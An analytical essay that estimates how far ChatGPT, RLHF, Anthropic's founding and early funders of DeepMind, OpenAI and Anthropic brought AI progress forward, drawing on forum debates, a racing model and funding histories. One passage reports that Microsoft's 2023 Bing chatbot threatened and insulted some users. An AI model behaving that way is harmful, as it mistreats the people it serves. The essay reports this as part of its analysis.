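Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to succeed. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. But within two months ChatGPT had more than 30 million users according to people inside OpenAI, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million.

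Google's management declared a "code red". Grant and Metz reported in December 2022 that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved teams from across the company onto new AI products in time for a conference the following May. On 6 February Google announced Bard, a chatbot that used its LaMDA model (Fortune, 2023), and it launched the chatbot in March. Baidu was preparing to release its own chatbot the same month. By then, The Star's *These are ChatGPT’s strongest competitors right now* (2023) described a growing number of companies, large and small, trying to overtake OpenAI.

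Google might have entered the market soon anyway. In 2025 Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, once the quality was good enough for a product with Google's name on it (Fortune (2025)). But a chief executive whose company came second has an incentive to say this. Google had announced LaMDA eighteen months before ChatGPT and kept it from the public. Grant and Metz give a commercial reason for hesitating: people who get a perfect answer don't click on advertisements. If nobody else had moved first, a delay of a year seems as likely as a few months. But OpenAI was about to release GPT-4, which would have alarmed Google by spring 2023 even without ChatGPT.

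### Ten billion dollars or a few weeks

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so hastened its dangers. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who had sped AI up most, but not among the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum where many safety researchers write, thought this far too low. ChatGPT, in his view, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and RLHF deserved most of the credit. (Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI in January 2023 is a separate figure.)

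Habryka supported his number by starting from all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He guessed that this total could easily vary by half depending on the state of the market and on which products took off, and that products accounted for about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years, so he thought it reasonable to attribute $10 billion of that amount to it, or 8 to 20 percent.

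Christiano had at first objected that such claims add up to far too much, because OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the transformer, better chips and a dozen other things all influenced investment and can't each explain most of it. He then conceded that independent influences partly cancel out, so a hundred of them worth $10 billion each would typically shift investment by only $100 billion.

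Christiano accepted the $10 billion once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting, and he converted it into time. It is only 2 to 5 percent of the total, and the same share of a year is one to two and a half weeks. He estimated the effect of that much extra investment at one or two weeks, or less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release as a whole at one to four weeks.

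Habryka's own estimate was eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the new money would fund work aimed much more directly at AGI than average AI spending, making it three to five times as effective. Multiplying one to two and a half weeks by three to five gives about three to thirteen weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the competition between labs much more drastically.

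So the two men disagreed less than "$10 billion" and "a few weeks" suggest, and most of the remaining gap comes from the multiplier, which neither could measure. Another participant complained that the totals were inflated, and suggested about $50 billion for the largest companies together. A lower total would not change ChatGPT's share. If ChatGPT accounts for 8 to 20 percent of a quarter of all investment, it accounts for 2 to 5 percent of the total, however large the total is. The 8 to 20 percent estimate is the weak point, because it rests on little more than ChatGPT's fame. Spending on AI has grown enormously since, which makes Habryka's more drastic scenario look more plausible than it did at the time, though GPT-4 could have set off much the same boom a few months later.

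Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Habryka called RLHF the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a good deal since 2020, and that most people hadn't noticed because they had never had a free, simple way to try it. He thought training on well-written sample conversations would have worked almost as well as RLHF.

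In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that threatened and insulted some users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. But the chatbot also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

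DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, so Habryka was not quite right to add that no lab outside OpenAI and Anthropic had set up RLHF for itself. But Sparrow was not an independent discovery, because Irving, one of its senior authors, had moved to DeepMind. Christiano thought that even without him, John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. This is plausible, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Chatbots were about to become valuable, so a delay of more than a year seems very unlikely.

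### What another competitor does to safety

Habryka worried less about the lost weeks than about the number of companies that ChatGPT drew in. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already presented a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

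The number *μ* measures how much more skill matters than cutting corners. The other important number is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its care by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and each such win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, *ε*, in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the cost:

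*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half. Adding a third team lowers each team's level to one third and raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

The results change when teams know more. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with enmity set at 0.5.

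| What each team knows | *μ* | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 4 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 4 | 12% | 17% | 27% |

Adding a team reduces the danger only when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then feel safe enough to be careful, and only weak teams take risks. A weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At this level of enmity, adding a third team makes a disaster less likely when *μ* is above about 2.7.

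AI labs are probably not in that situation, because they publish test results, hire one another's staff and hear rumours, and so know a good deal about their rivals. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. The news about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot is an example. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think that dividing a team could help only in very specific situations, and only if the two halves could somehow forget each other's capabilities. Anthropic's founders had run OpenAI's largest project and knew its capabilities very well.

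The model leaves out the main argument for Anthropic, though. All its teams have the same motives, whereas Anthropic's founders said they would be more careful than their competitors and would lead them to be more careful too. A team that kept *s* at 1 whatever the others did would usually lose to equally capable teams that took fewer precautions. It could still make the world safer by persuading those teams, or a government, to raise their standards, but the model doesn't include persuasion. The model also doesn't include time, so it can't show whether a new competitor makes AI arrive sooner.

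### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Siméon Campos, a safety researcher, guessed in 2023 that Anthropic's existence had brought AI forward by three to five months, mainly because he believed OpenAI would otherwise have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later. He argued that hardly anyone else had a product as good as OpenAI's at the time, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relaxed. Instead, it had to respond to each new feature from Anthropic, such as a version of Claude that could read 100,000 tokens at once. He expected the effect to grow, because earlier products bring in money and talent earlier.

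Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, replied that releasing a product some months early speeds up the arrival of the most powerful AI by less than that. He argued that OpenAI and Google already had plenty of money and would have continued their research during a delay. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive whenever people first used a chatbot. A later release would also have meant that governments started paying attention later. And if several inevitable steps all happen three months sooner, the final result comes at most three months sooner.

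Karnofsky has an obvious interest in the matter, but he is right to distinguish products from research. ChatGPT ran on a model OpenAI already had, so releasing it early taught OpenAI about users and attracted investors without making the next model ready any sooner. Christiano and Habryka's estimates of how early it came out range from one week to sixteen, and the rumour about Anthropic was only one of the reasons for the release. Anthropic's part in this probably accounts for a few weeks, less than Campos's lower figure. His estimate also includes competition over features during 2023, which is harder to dismiss.

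Ellen, who has supported AI Safety Camp, a training programme for safety researchers, makes a much broader charge. He argues that Amodei's group sped AI up twice, first by scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then by starting a company that competed on capability while claiming to put safety first. He thinks this shortened the time to powerful AI so much that nothing else the group did could make up for it. He also argues that by calling the work safe, the group made it harder for people who worried about AI to oppose it.

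Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he credits Amodei's circle with removing most of the obstacles. Evidence from other labs suggests one to three years for OpenAI as a whole and about one for Amodei. On either estimate, most of this speedup came before Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so founding Anthropic can be blamed only for what changed afterwards. Through the end of 2023, the main changes were that some releases came sooner and there was one more strong competitor.

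One Anthropic employee, who joined in 2021, answered that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong. He also disagreed with Ellen about whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could serve safety. Before joining, he had written down things that would make him resign, and he said none had happened. He gave few details, partly because much of what he knew was confidential, so outsiders can't check his answer. Another defender argued, without relying on inside knowledge, that if people who worry about AI refuse to work on the most capable models, the main effect is that people who worry less build them, and any delay is small by comparison.

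A statement of 18 November 2026, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited its February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, and the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so they probably disagreed about whether speeding AI up was wrong. Both complaints concern Anthropic's recent conduct, so they help little in judging how much its founding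 sped AI up.

### Would somebody have left OpenAI anyway?

Many people have left OpenAI to start companies. Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues left in 2017 to found Covariant, which makes software for robots. David Luan, a former vice-president of engineering at OpenAI, co-founded Adept in 2022 to build AI that operates other software, and Aravind Srinivas co-founded the search company Perplexity the same year. Musk started xAI in 2023. Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

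This record makes it very likely that some group would have left OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence that the group would have competed with OpenAI by 2022. Of the companies that former employees started before ChatGPT, only Anthropic built a general chatbot to rival it. Sutskever and Murati left after ChatGPT, which was part of the reason investors were offering huge sums to anyone with their experience.

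Google's former employees are better evidence that competition was coming. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas, who had led work on Google's chatbots, left in 2021 because the company wouldn't release what they had built. Their company, Character.AI, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. So OpenAI's executives had a real competitor to worry about even without the rumour, although Character.AI offered conversations with invented characters more than help with work.

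As a rough guess, there was a 60 percent chance that other people from OpenAI or Google would have founded a lab like Anthropic by the end of 2024, but perhaps only a 20 percent chance by the end of 2021. A later group would also have been less likely to include so many of the people behind GPT-3. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, it might have finished GPT-4 sooner with their help, but it would also have kept some of the employees most inclined to argue for releasing it later.

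## The early funders and whether their money was replaceable, 2010 to 2022

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent years on research before they had much to sell, so at first they depended on money from a few rich people and organisations. Several of these funders feared powerful AI, and critics now accuse them of funding its development. The funders usually reply that somebody else would have provided the money.

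| Date | Funder | Lab | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2011 | Peter Thiel, through Founders Fund | DeepMind | £1.4 million of £2 million | Shares |
| 2011 to 2013 | Jaan Tallinn's fund | DeepMind | About 1 percent of the company | Shares, bought after the first round |
| Before 2014 | Elon Musk | DeepMind | A minority stake | Shares |
| From 2016 | Elon Musk | OpenAI | About $38 million | Gifts |
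| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | A grant without shares, but with a board seat |
| July 2019 | Microsoft | OpenAI | $1 billion | Shares with a limited return |
| May 2021 | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million | Shares |
| April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried and others | Anthropic | $580 million, about $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's side | Shares, without votes for Bankman-Fried's side |

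### Testing whether money was replaceable

Money is easier to replace than a researcher, because any investor's dollars buy the same chips. But the lab has to find the other investor first, and how long that takes depends on who else is willing at that date. The search holds the lab back only if it outlasts the money in the bank:

delay to the lab = time to find another funder − time until the money runs out (or zero, if that is negative)

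If a lab needs five months to find another investor, it loses little more than its managers' time when it has eight months of cash, but has to shrink or stop work for three months when it has only two.

An investor may also offer things that a replacement would not. Some take an active role on the lab's board, and others have a reputation that can attract more investors and recruits.

### Thiel and DeepMind's first round

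Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had for years supported the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on making superhuman AI safe. The singularity is the point at which machines surpass people and technology advances much faster. The two men worried about different things. *DeepMind and Google* recounts a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit in which Thiel said his biggest fear was not a robot uprising but that the singularity would take too long to come.

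Hassabis and Legg spoke at the next Summit, in San Francisco in August 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis talked about chess, which Thiel had also played seriously, and Thiel invited the founders back to present their company.

The founders could probably have met Thiel without Yudkowsky's introduction, since Thiel supported the conference, they were speaking at it, and they had good reason to look for him there. The conference itself would have been harder to replace. There were few other places where a billionaire could meet two people who wanted to build AGI.

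Thiel's money is more likely to have been hard for DeepMind to replace, since he supplied 70 percent of the funding. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* lists at least one other willing investor, the Hong Kong firm Horizons Ventures, alongside Founders Fund in February 2011. However, joining a round that already includes a famous investor is much easier than going first. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, might also have invested, since he backed Vicarious, DeepMind's closest counterpart, and sat on its board. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, missed DeepMind's first round but invested in the next two.

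Suppose that, without Thiel, each of these three would have agreed to invest first at a rate of 0.3 a year. The combined rate is 0.9, so DeepMind would have waited about 13 months for a backer on average, with a 17 percent chance of still having none after two years. By then the founders might have had to give up or take other jobs. The rates are guesses, but they illustrate how much a first investor can matter in an unfashionable field.

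The effect on AI as a whole was smaller. DeepMind's Atari program relied on GPU code written for AlexNet in 2012, so a lab that opened a year later would have spent less time waiting for deep networks to work. Even if DeepMind had never existed, the Atari result would probably have come only a year or two later.

Thiel may have had as much influence by ceasing to fund DeepMind in late 2012, when it had become too expensive and mainstream for him. millicosm describes how the company had enough money in 2010 but later ran uncomfortably short and sold itself to Google. Without Thiel, it also looked doubtful that Musk could raise enough for his rival bid. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that an independent lab can raise that much, though with difficulty, so a more patient Thiel might have kept DeepMind independent for some years. He had plenty of say, because Founders Fund held 27 percent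 of the shares at the time of the sale and Hassabis held 21 percent, according to company records analysed in Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*.

Tallinn's 1 percent, by contrast, was easy to replace. DeepMind already had several backers when he invested, and any of them could have bought his shares. His refusal would have delayed the company by a few weeks at most. Musk's money was probably just as replaceable, but he boasted about the investment to Larry Page, which another investor might not have done.

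### Musk's gifts and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Musk was OpenAI's largest early donor, and his money was hardest to replace at the start, when it reassured recruits that the lab would last. Its later importance is easier to judge because he withdrew his support. OpenAI published GPT-1 four months after he left the board in February 2018. The lab survived the loss of its main donor, but the loss pushed the remaining founders towards taking investors.

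A grant of $10 million a year for three years from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely finance, helped keep OpenAI going. The grant's second year and the first months of its third fell between Musk's departure and Microsoft's investment. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) bases the case for the grant on the partnership it started. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

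OpenAI had asked only for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading labs trying to build AI that would transform the world. It thought that if such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risks. It also said that it didn't like to supply too much of any organisation's budget, and was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had other large donors, which also made Open Philanthropy's money easier to replace.

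The same document discloses that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He was therefore not a detached judge of the lab, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

Moskovitz later reread messages from the time and discussed them with Karnofsky. He puts the chance that OpenAI needed the grant to get started at effectively zero, which is plainly right, since the lab was already more than a year old. He thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have set up its for-profit arm and looked for investors before 2019. Other donors might also have given more. He recalls that Altman offered the board seat as a friendly invitation and was not selling it to avoid a worse deal. He even hopes the grant slowed AI down a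 little.

One critic replied that research is a gamble, so extra money buys extra chances. Imagine an urn in which 1 percent of the balls are winners, a winner being a model impressive enough to attract a company like Microsoft. Each draw costs $1 million. The chance of at least one winner in *n* draws is then:

1 − 0.99^*n*

With only the $30 million grant, the lab has a 26 percent chance. If other donors have already given $100 million, the grant raises the chance from 63 to 73 percent. The critic accepted that the grant adds less as other funding grows.

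Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad, because a lab doesn't need a jackpot to keep going. He had watched Vicarious raise several rounds on smaller achievements and a good story. To replace the grant, OpenAI would have had to find only $30 million elsewhere, and its first donors had in theory pledged up to $1 billion. His experience gives his view some weight, but 2018 was a difficult year to raise money. Musk had left and was predicting failure, and the remaining pledges were less dependable without the most prominent donor. Without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have become a for-profit some months earlier and on slightly worse terms.

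### What OpenAI got besides the money

Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if Open Philanthropy's $30 million meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else from the grant, which he said was endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A young researcher who worried about AI could reasonably conclude from this that OpenAI was a good place to work.

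Years later, a defender of the grant accepted much of this but still called it quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had ever made. He thought the sum was trivial compared with the value of the people who went to work at OpenAI from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good. He guessed that these people had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, which he said was higher than most people's estimates. But he didn't think the grant was the reason most of them were there.

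If only the running total of spending matters, a $30 million gift saves about 80 minutes in a field that spends $200 billion a year, Habryka's lower figure for 2023. If the grant's endorsement accounts for 5 percent of the staff's effect, guessed at six months to three years, the endorsement saves nine days to eight weeks. Even a weak influence on where people worked would therefore have a much larger effect than the money.

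The range looks high. Other labs' progress suggests that OpenAI as a whole brought large language models forward by one to three years, so three years would credit this one group with all of OpenAI's effect, including Radford's and Sutskever's work. The grant's share of the credit is also limited because Amodei and Christiano, the group's most influential members, were already OpenAI researchers in March 2017, according to the grant's own paperwork. The grant may have helped persuade them to stay, or others to follow.

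Karnofsky defended the grant on different grounds in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and was probably more interested in AI's risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's record, because much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in the lab's early decisions. He did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

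His argument about OpenAI's replacement is reasonable, but it can't justify this grant if OpenAI would have existed without it. In that case, his defense depends on the board seat having changed something. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that influence on a board is hard to prove. According to one second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy employee said that the seat had led to improvements, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. Outsiders therefore can't verify the benefits, and they can only guess at the grant's downsides.

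### Microsoft in 2019

Few organisations could have matched Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures had already invested in OpenAI's for-profit arm, but they put in much less. Google and Amazon had the cash and the computers, but Google would have been funding a direct competitor, which leaves Amazon as the obvious substitute.

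OpenAI did not need all of Microsoft's $1 billion to build GPT-3. Training it cost perhaps $5 million, and a much smaller investment would have been enough to cover that along with salaries, failed experiments and access to a large enough cluster. The rest of the money mattered more for GPT-4 and for OpenAI's ability to keep its staff. If Microsoft had declined to invest, GPT-3 might have come a few months later, while OpenAI negotiated with another backer and moved its software to other machines.

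### Anthropic's first round

Anthropic raised its first money in a more crowded field. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei approached Tallinn and others for investment early in 2021. In May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Tallinn led the round. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the other investors.

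Tallinn says that critics who ask why he invests in something he fears usually assume, wrongly, that AI would not have happened without him, or would have happened much more slowly. In his view, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and in most alternative histories venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He thinks Anthropic might even have got a better price, but that its founders turned to people like him because they didn't want investors' demand for profit to drive their early strategy.

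Anjney Midha, another early investor, remembers the fundraising differently from Tallinn. 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) advertises his account of how 21 of 22 venture firms turned the company down. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic* adds that Midha made the introductions himself, that most of the firms asked what GPT-3 was, and that the founders cut their target from $500 million to $100 million. That summary may be unreliable, because it also puts Bankman-Fried in the first round, which Tallinn denies. Midha also has reason to remember the investment as a risk few others would take, just as Tallinn has reason to remember it as ordinary.

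If Midha's count is right, Tallinn is too confident. Most of the companies Tallinn has in mind raised their money later, shortly before or after ChatGPT made investors eager to fund AI. Still, one firm in 22 agreed to invest in Anthropic. If each further firm had the same chance of agreeing, Anthropic would have needed 22 more meetings on average to get another yes, or 11 weeks at two meetings a week. One venture firm would have been very unlikely to put $100 million into a company without a product, so the founders would have had to find several firms this way or start smaller. If none of the investors who cared about safety had taken part, a delay of three to nine months seems likely. If only Tallinn had refused, the delay would have been shorter, unless the others were waiting for someone to lead.

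Tallinn concedes that being able to cite sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. One critic argues that most early employees joined because people in AI safety seemed to approve of the company, and that this approval therefore accounts for a large part of what Anthropic is now worth. Hoffman made the same argument about OpenAI, but it applies better to Anthropic, because a lab that presents safety as its reason for existing has more to gain from the approval of safety-minded people than a lab with several other attractions.

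### When investors who reason alike choose together

Tallinn admits that one objection is fair. Suppose Anthropic needs $100 million and twelve worried investors are each ready to put in $10 million. Each can truthfully say that the round will close without them, because the other eleven have more than enough. If all twelve reason this way and invest, together they fund a company that none of them feels responsible for. The outcome is overdetermined, like the invention of calculus, except that the investors can foresee it.

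People usually make a decision by treating everyone else's choices as fixed and asking what their own would change. In functional decision theory, which researchers close to Yudkowsky developed, a person instead compares what would happen if everyone who reasons the same way made one choice or the other. If the twelve investors think alike, each should compare what happens if all of them invest with what happens if none does. An investor then cannot justify declining on the grounds that somebody else will pay, because the others would decline for the same reason.

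How much this matters depends on how many people share the reasoning. If only two investors think alike, both drop out and the remaining ten still close the round. If three drop out, the round falls $10 million short.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who devised a related theory, turned down an invitation to invest in that first round, which he says valued Anthropic at $1 billion. Tallinn cited this refusal when he accepted the objection. But Dai replied that he had not been applying any such theory and doesn't recommend using one here. He is confused about how these theories work in practice, and he suspects that different people's decisions are hardly linked in the way the theories require. People differ in their appetite for risk, their ethics and their opinion of Anthropic, so almost no one may reason like a given person except copies of that person in other possible worlds. In that case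 the theory leads to the same decision as ordinary reasoning, and Tallinn can go back to asking what his own money changed.

The round gives Dai some support, because he and Tallinn belonged to the same circle, had the same fears and received the same offer, but chose differently. There is still an objection based on ordinary cause and effect. Investors watch one another, and a well-known investor who leads a round persuades others to join. If two investors joined because of Tallinn, the round would have lost all three had he refused.

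Dai did not invest because he did not want to suggest that another AI lab was a good idea, or that he trusted its leaders to be careful enough. He also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. He had wondered whether Anthropic wanted people worried about AI as investors so that they could keep watch over it. But as he remembers the terms, their money would have gone through a separate legal vehicle whose manager held the votes, so Anthropic would have had their names as backers without giving them any control.

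Someone later told Dai that he could have taken the shares and criticised Anthropic anyway. Another participant doubted it, saying that companies shut critical investors out of later rounds and that a large stake makes it painful to support strict regulation. Tallinn is at least a partial counterexample. In December 2026, while still a major investor in Anthropic, he called for a halt to training further AI models (Daily Baltic, *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction*, 2026).

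Tallinn describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. His giving rises and falls with his wealth, and his shares are worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when he thinks safety work most needs money. By the summer of 2025 Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion, so an early stake had grown up to 170-fold, before allowing for the new shares issued since. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn has named a lack of ready cash as one of the things that limited his grants. If AI advances quickly enough, the money could come too late to pay for the safety work.

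### Bankman-Fried's half a billion

Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second round in April 2022. The round raised $580 million, almost five times as much as the first, and two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part. This money was the hardest of Anthropic's early funding to replace, because the company still had no product and the venture firms that had refused to help with $100 million a year earlier were unlikely to offer five times as much.

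But the difficult period soon ended. FTX collapsed in November, ChatGPT came out the same month, and by early 2023 Google had agreed to invest about $300 million in Anthropic. Anthropic therefore needed other money for less than a year, and it still had part of its first round. Without Bankman-Fried, it would probably have rented fewer chips and trained smaller models during 2022. Claude might then not have been ready that autumn, OpenAI's executives would not have heard the rumour about it that worried them, and ChatGPT might have come out with GPT-4 the following March.

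## How much of the speed-up remains by 2026

Thiel's money may have let DeepMind open a year sooner, and OpenAI probably brought models like GPT-3 forward by one to three years. AI won't necessarily still be that far ahead at the end of 2026, because a field that starts later can move faster. How much of the head start remains depends largely on whether progress was limited by compute or by ideas.

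### An earlier start and an earlier finish

If AGI depends only on compute and arrives in the year when enough of it becomes affordable, then OpenAI brought GPT-3 and GPT-4 forward without changing the date of AGI, because chips would have reached the necessary price in the same year. In that case, a field that started late would catch up completely by the time AGI arrived.

Now suppose that compute is plentiful and AGI requires a series of ideas that people can only discover in order. Someone who finds one of them two years early then brings AGI forward by two years, and without that person the field would stay two years behind.

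Real progress needs both, and a lab can to some extent make up for a worse method with more compute. The outcome then depends on how fast the late field moves. Let *d* be the number of years by which it starts late, *S* the number of years the early field takes from start to finish, and *k* the late field's speed relative to the early one:

delay at the finish = *d* − *S* × (1 − 1/*k*) (or zero, if that is negative)

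If the early field takes 20 years and the late one starts ten years behind at the same speed, the late one also finishes ten years behind. If it moves one and a half times as fast, it finishes three years and four months behind, and if it moves twice as fast, both finish at the same time.

The main reason to expect a late field to move faster is hardware overhang, the unused computing power that would have built up. If chips halve in price every two years, a lab that starts ten years late gets 32 times as much compute for its money, so it can skip the small models. More people can also afford to try. One safety researcher, who used to work on fringe AI projects for fun, argued in 2023 that hobbyists would have noticed what the latest gaming cards could do even if no lab had been aiming at AGI.

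Nvidia has added circuits for AI to its chips because AI labs buy them, so in a world where AI started late, chips would be cheap but less suited to the work. Labs there would also have to learn how to keep thousands of chips working on one model. PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development*, a machine-written summary, describes an analysis that looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no clear example.

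### Guesses at the total

Habryka wrote in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) that people who worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and seemed to have had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He gave no figure. One reader had assumed people meant a speed-up of 10 to 40 years. Another saw no argument for more than about five, because chips would have become cheap enough for somebody to try within a decade.

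Luke Drago makes the largest claim in *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute. He lists three choices that made little commercial sense at the time: Google published the transformer, donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released a chatbot that most of its staff expected to fail. As a result, he writes, "we are decades closer to general intelligence".

| Who and when | What they imagine away | Speed-up | Reasoning |
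|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | His own work at OpenAI | A few days | Other methods would have worked almost as well |
| Campos, 2023 | Anthropic | 3 to 5 months | OpenAI would have released its products later |
| A forum commenter, about 2025 | Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and any direct replacement | 6 to 12 months by 2025 | Thinking machines were already a familiar idea |
| A defender of Open Philanthropy's grant | The effective altruists who worked at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years | Their work mattered far more than the grant |
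| A forum commenter, 2023 | The early influence of people worried about AI | Under 4 years | Cheaper chips would let a late field catch up |
| A second commenter, 2023 | The same | About 5 years on average | None given |
| A third commenter, 2023 | The same | More than 10 years, with a probability of 3 percent | The date depends on details, but not by that much |
| A forum commenter, 2023 | OpenAI | 3 to 7 years for a product like ChatGPT | Few labs could have scaled up GPT-2, and fewer would have |
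| Drago, 2025 | The three choices above | Decades | Experts' forecasts of AGI have become ten times shorter since 2020 |

These estimates are all judgements rather than measurements. They also concern different milestones, and a product like ChatGPT could arrive five years late even if AGI arrived only two years late.

Drago's reasoning is the weakest, because experts may have shortened their forecasts only to correct an earlier mistake. If AGI was always going to arrive in 2035, experts who once expected it in 2070 could now expect it in 2035 without anyone having sped it up. The estimate of 3 to 7 years for OpenAI is easier to defend, but it gives too little weight to Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, which were already building larger language models.

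### Does technology follow a fixed order?

If technology develops in a fixed order whatever people choose, the founders' effects should fade. Barnett and colleagues argued in October 2025 that it does. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but can't keep it from reaching the bottom. For example, in 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and passing a current through it. They also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, tax collectors and professional armies, though their societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

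Their example from AI is the short gap between the first adequate supply of chips and GPT-4, which makes very long delays hard to believe. The supply of chips kept growing, so by the mid-2020s many companies could have afforded such a model. GPT-4 would have come ten years late only if all of them had ignored the possibility of building it.

The essay is more about the order of inventions than their dates. Barnett and his co-authors accept that people can delay a technology, and write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. If they are right, a founder could still have moved the whole sequence by several years.

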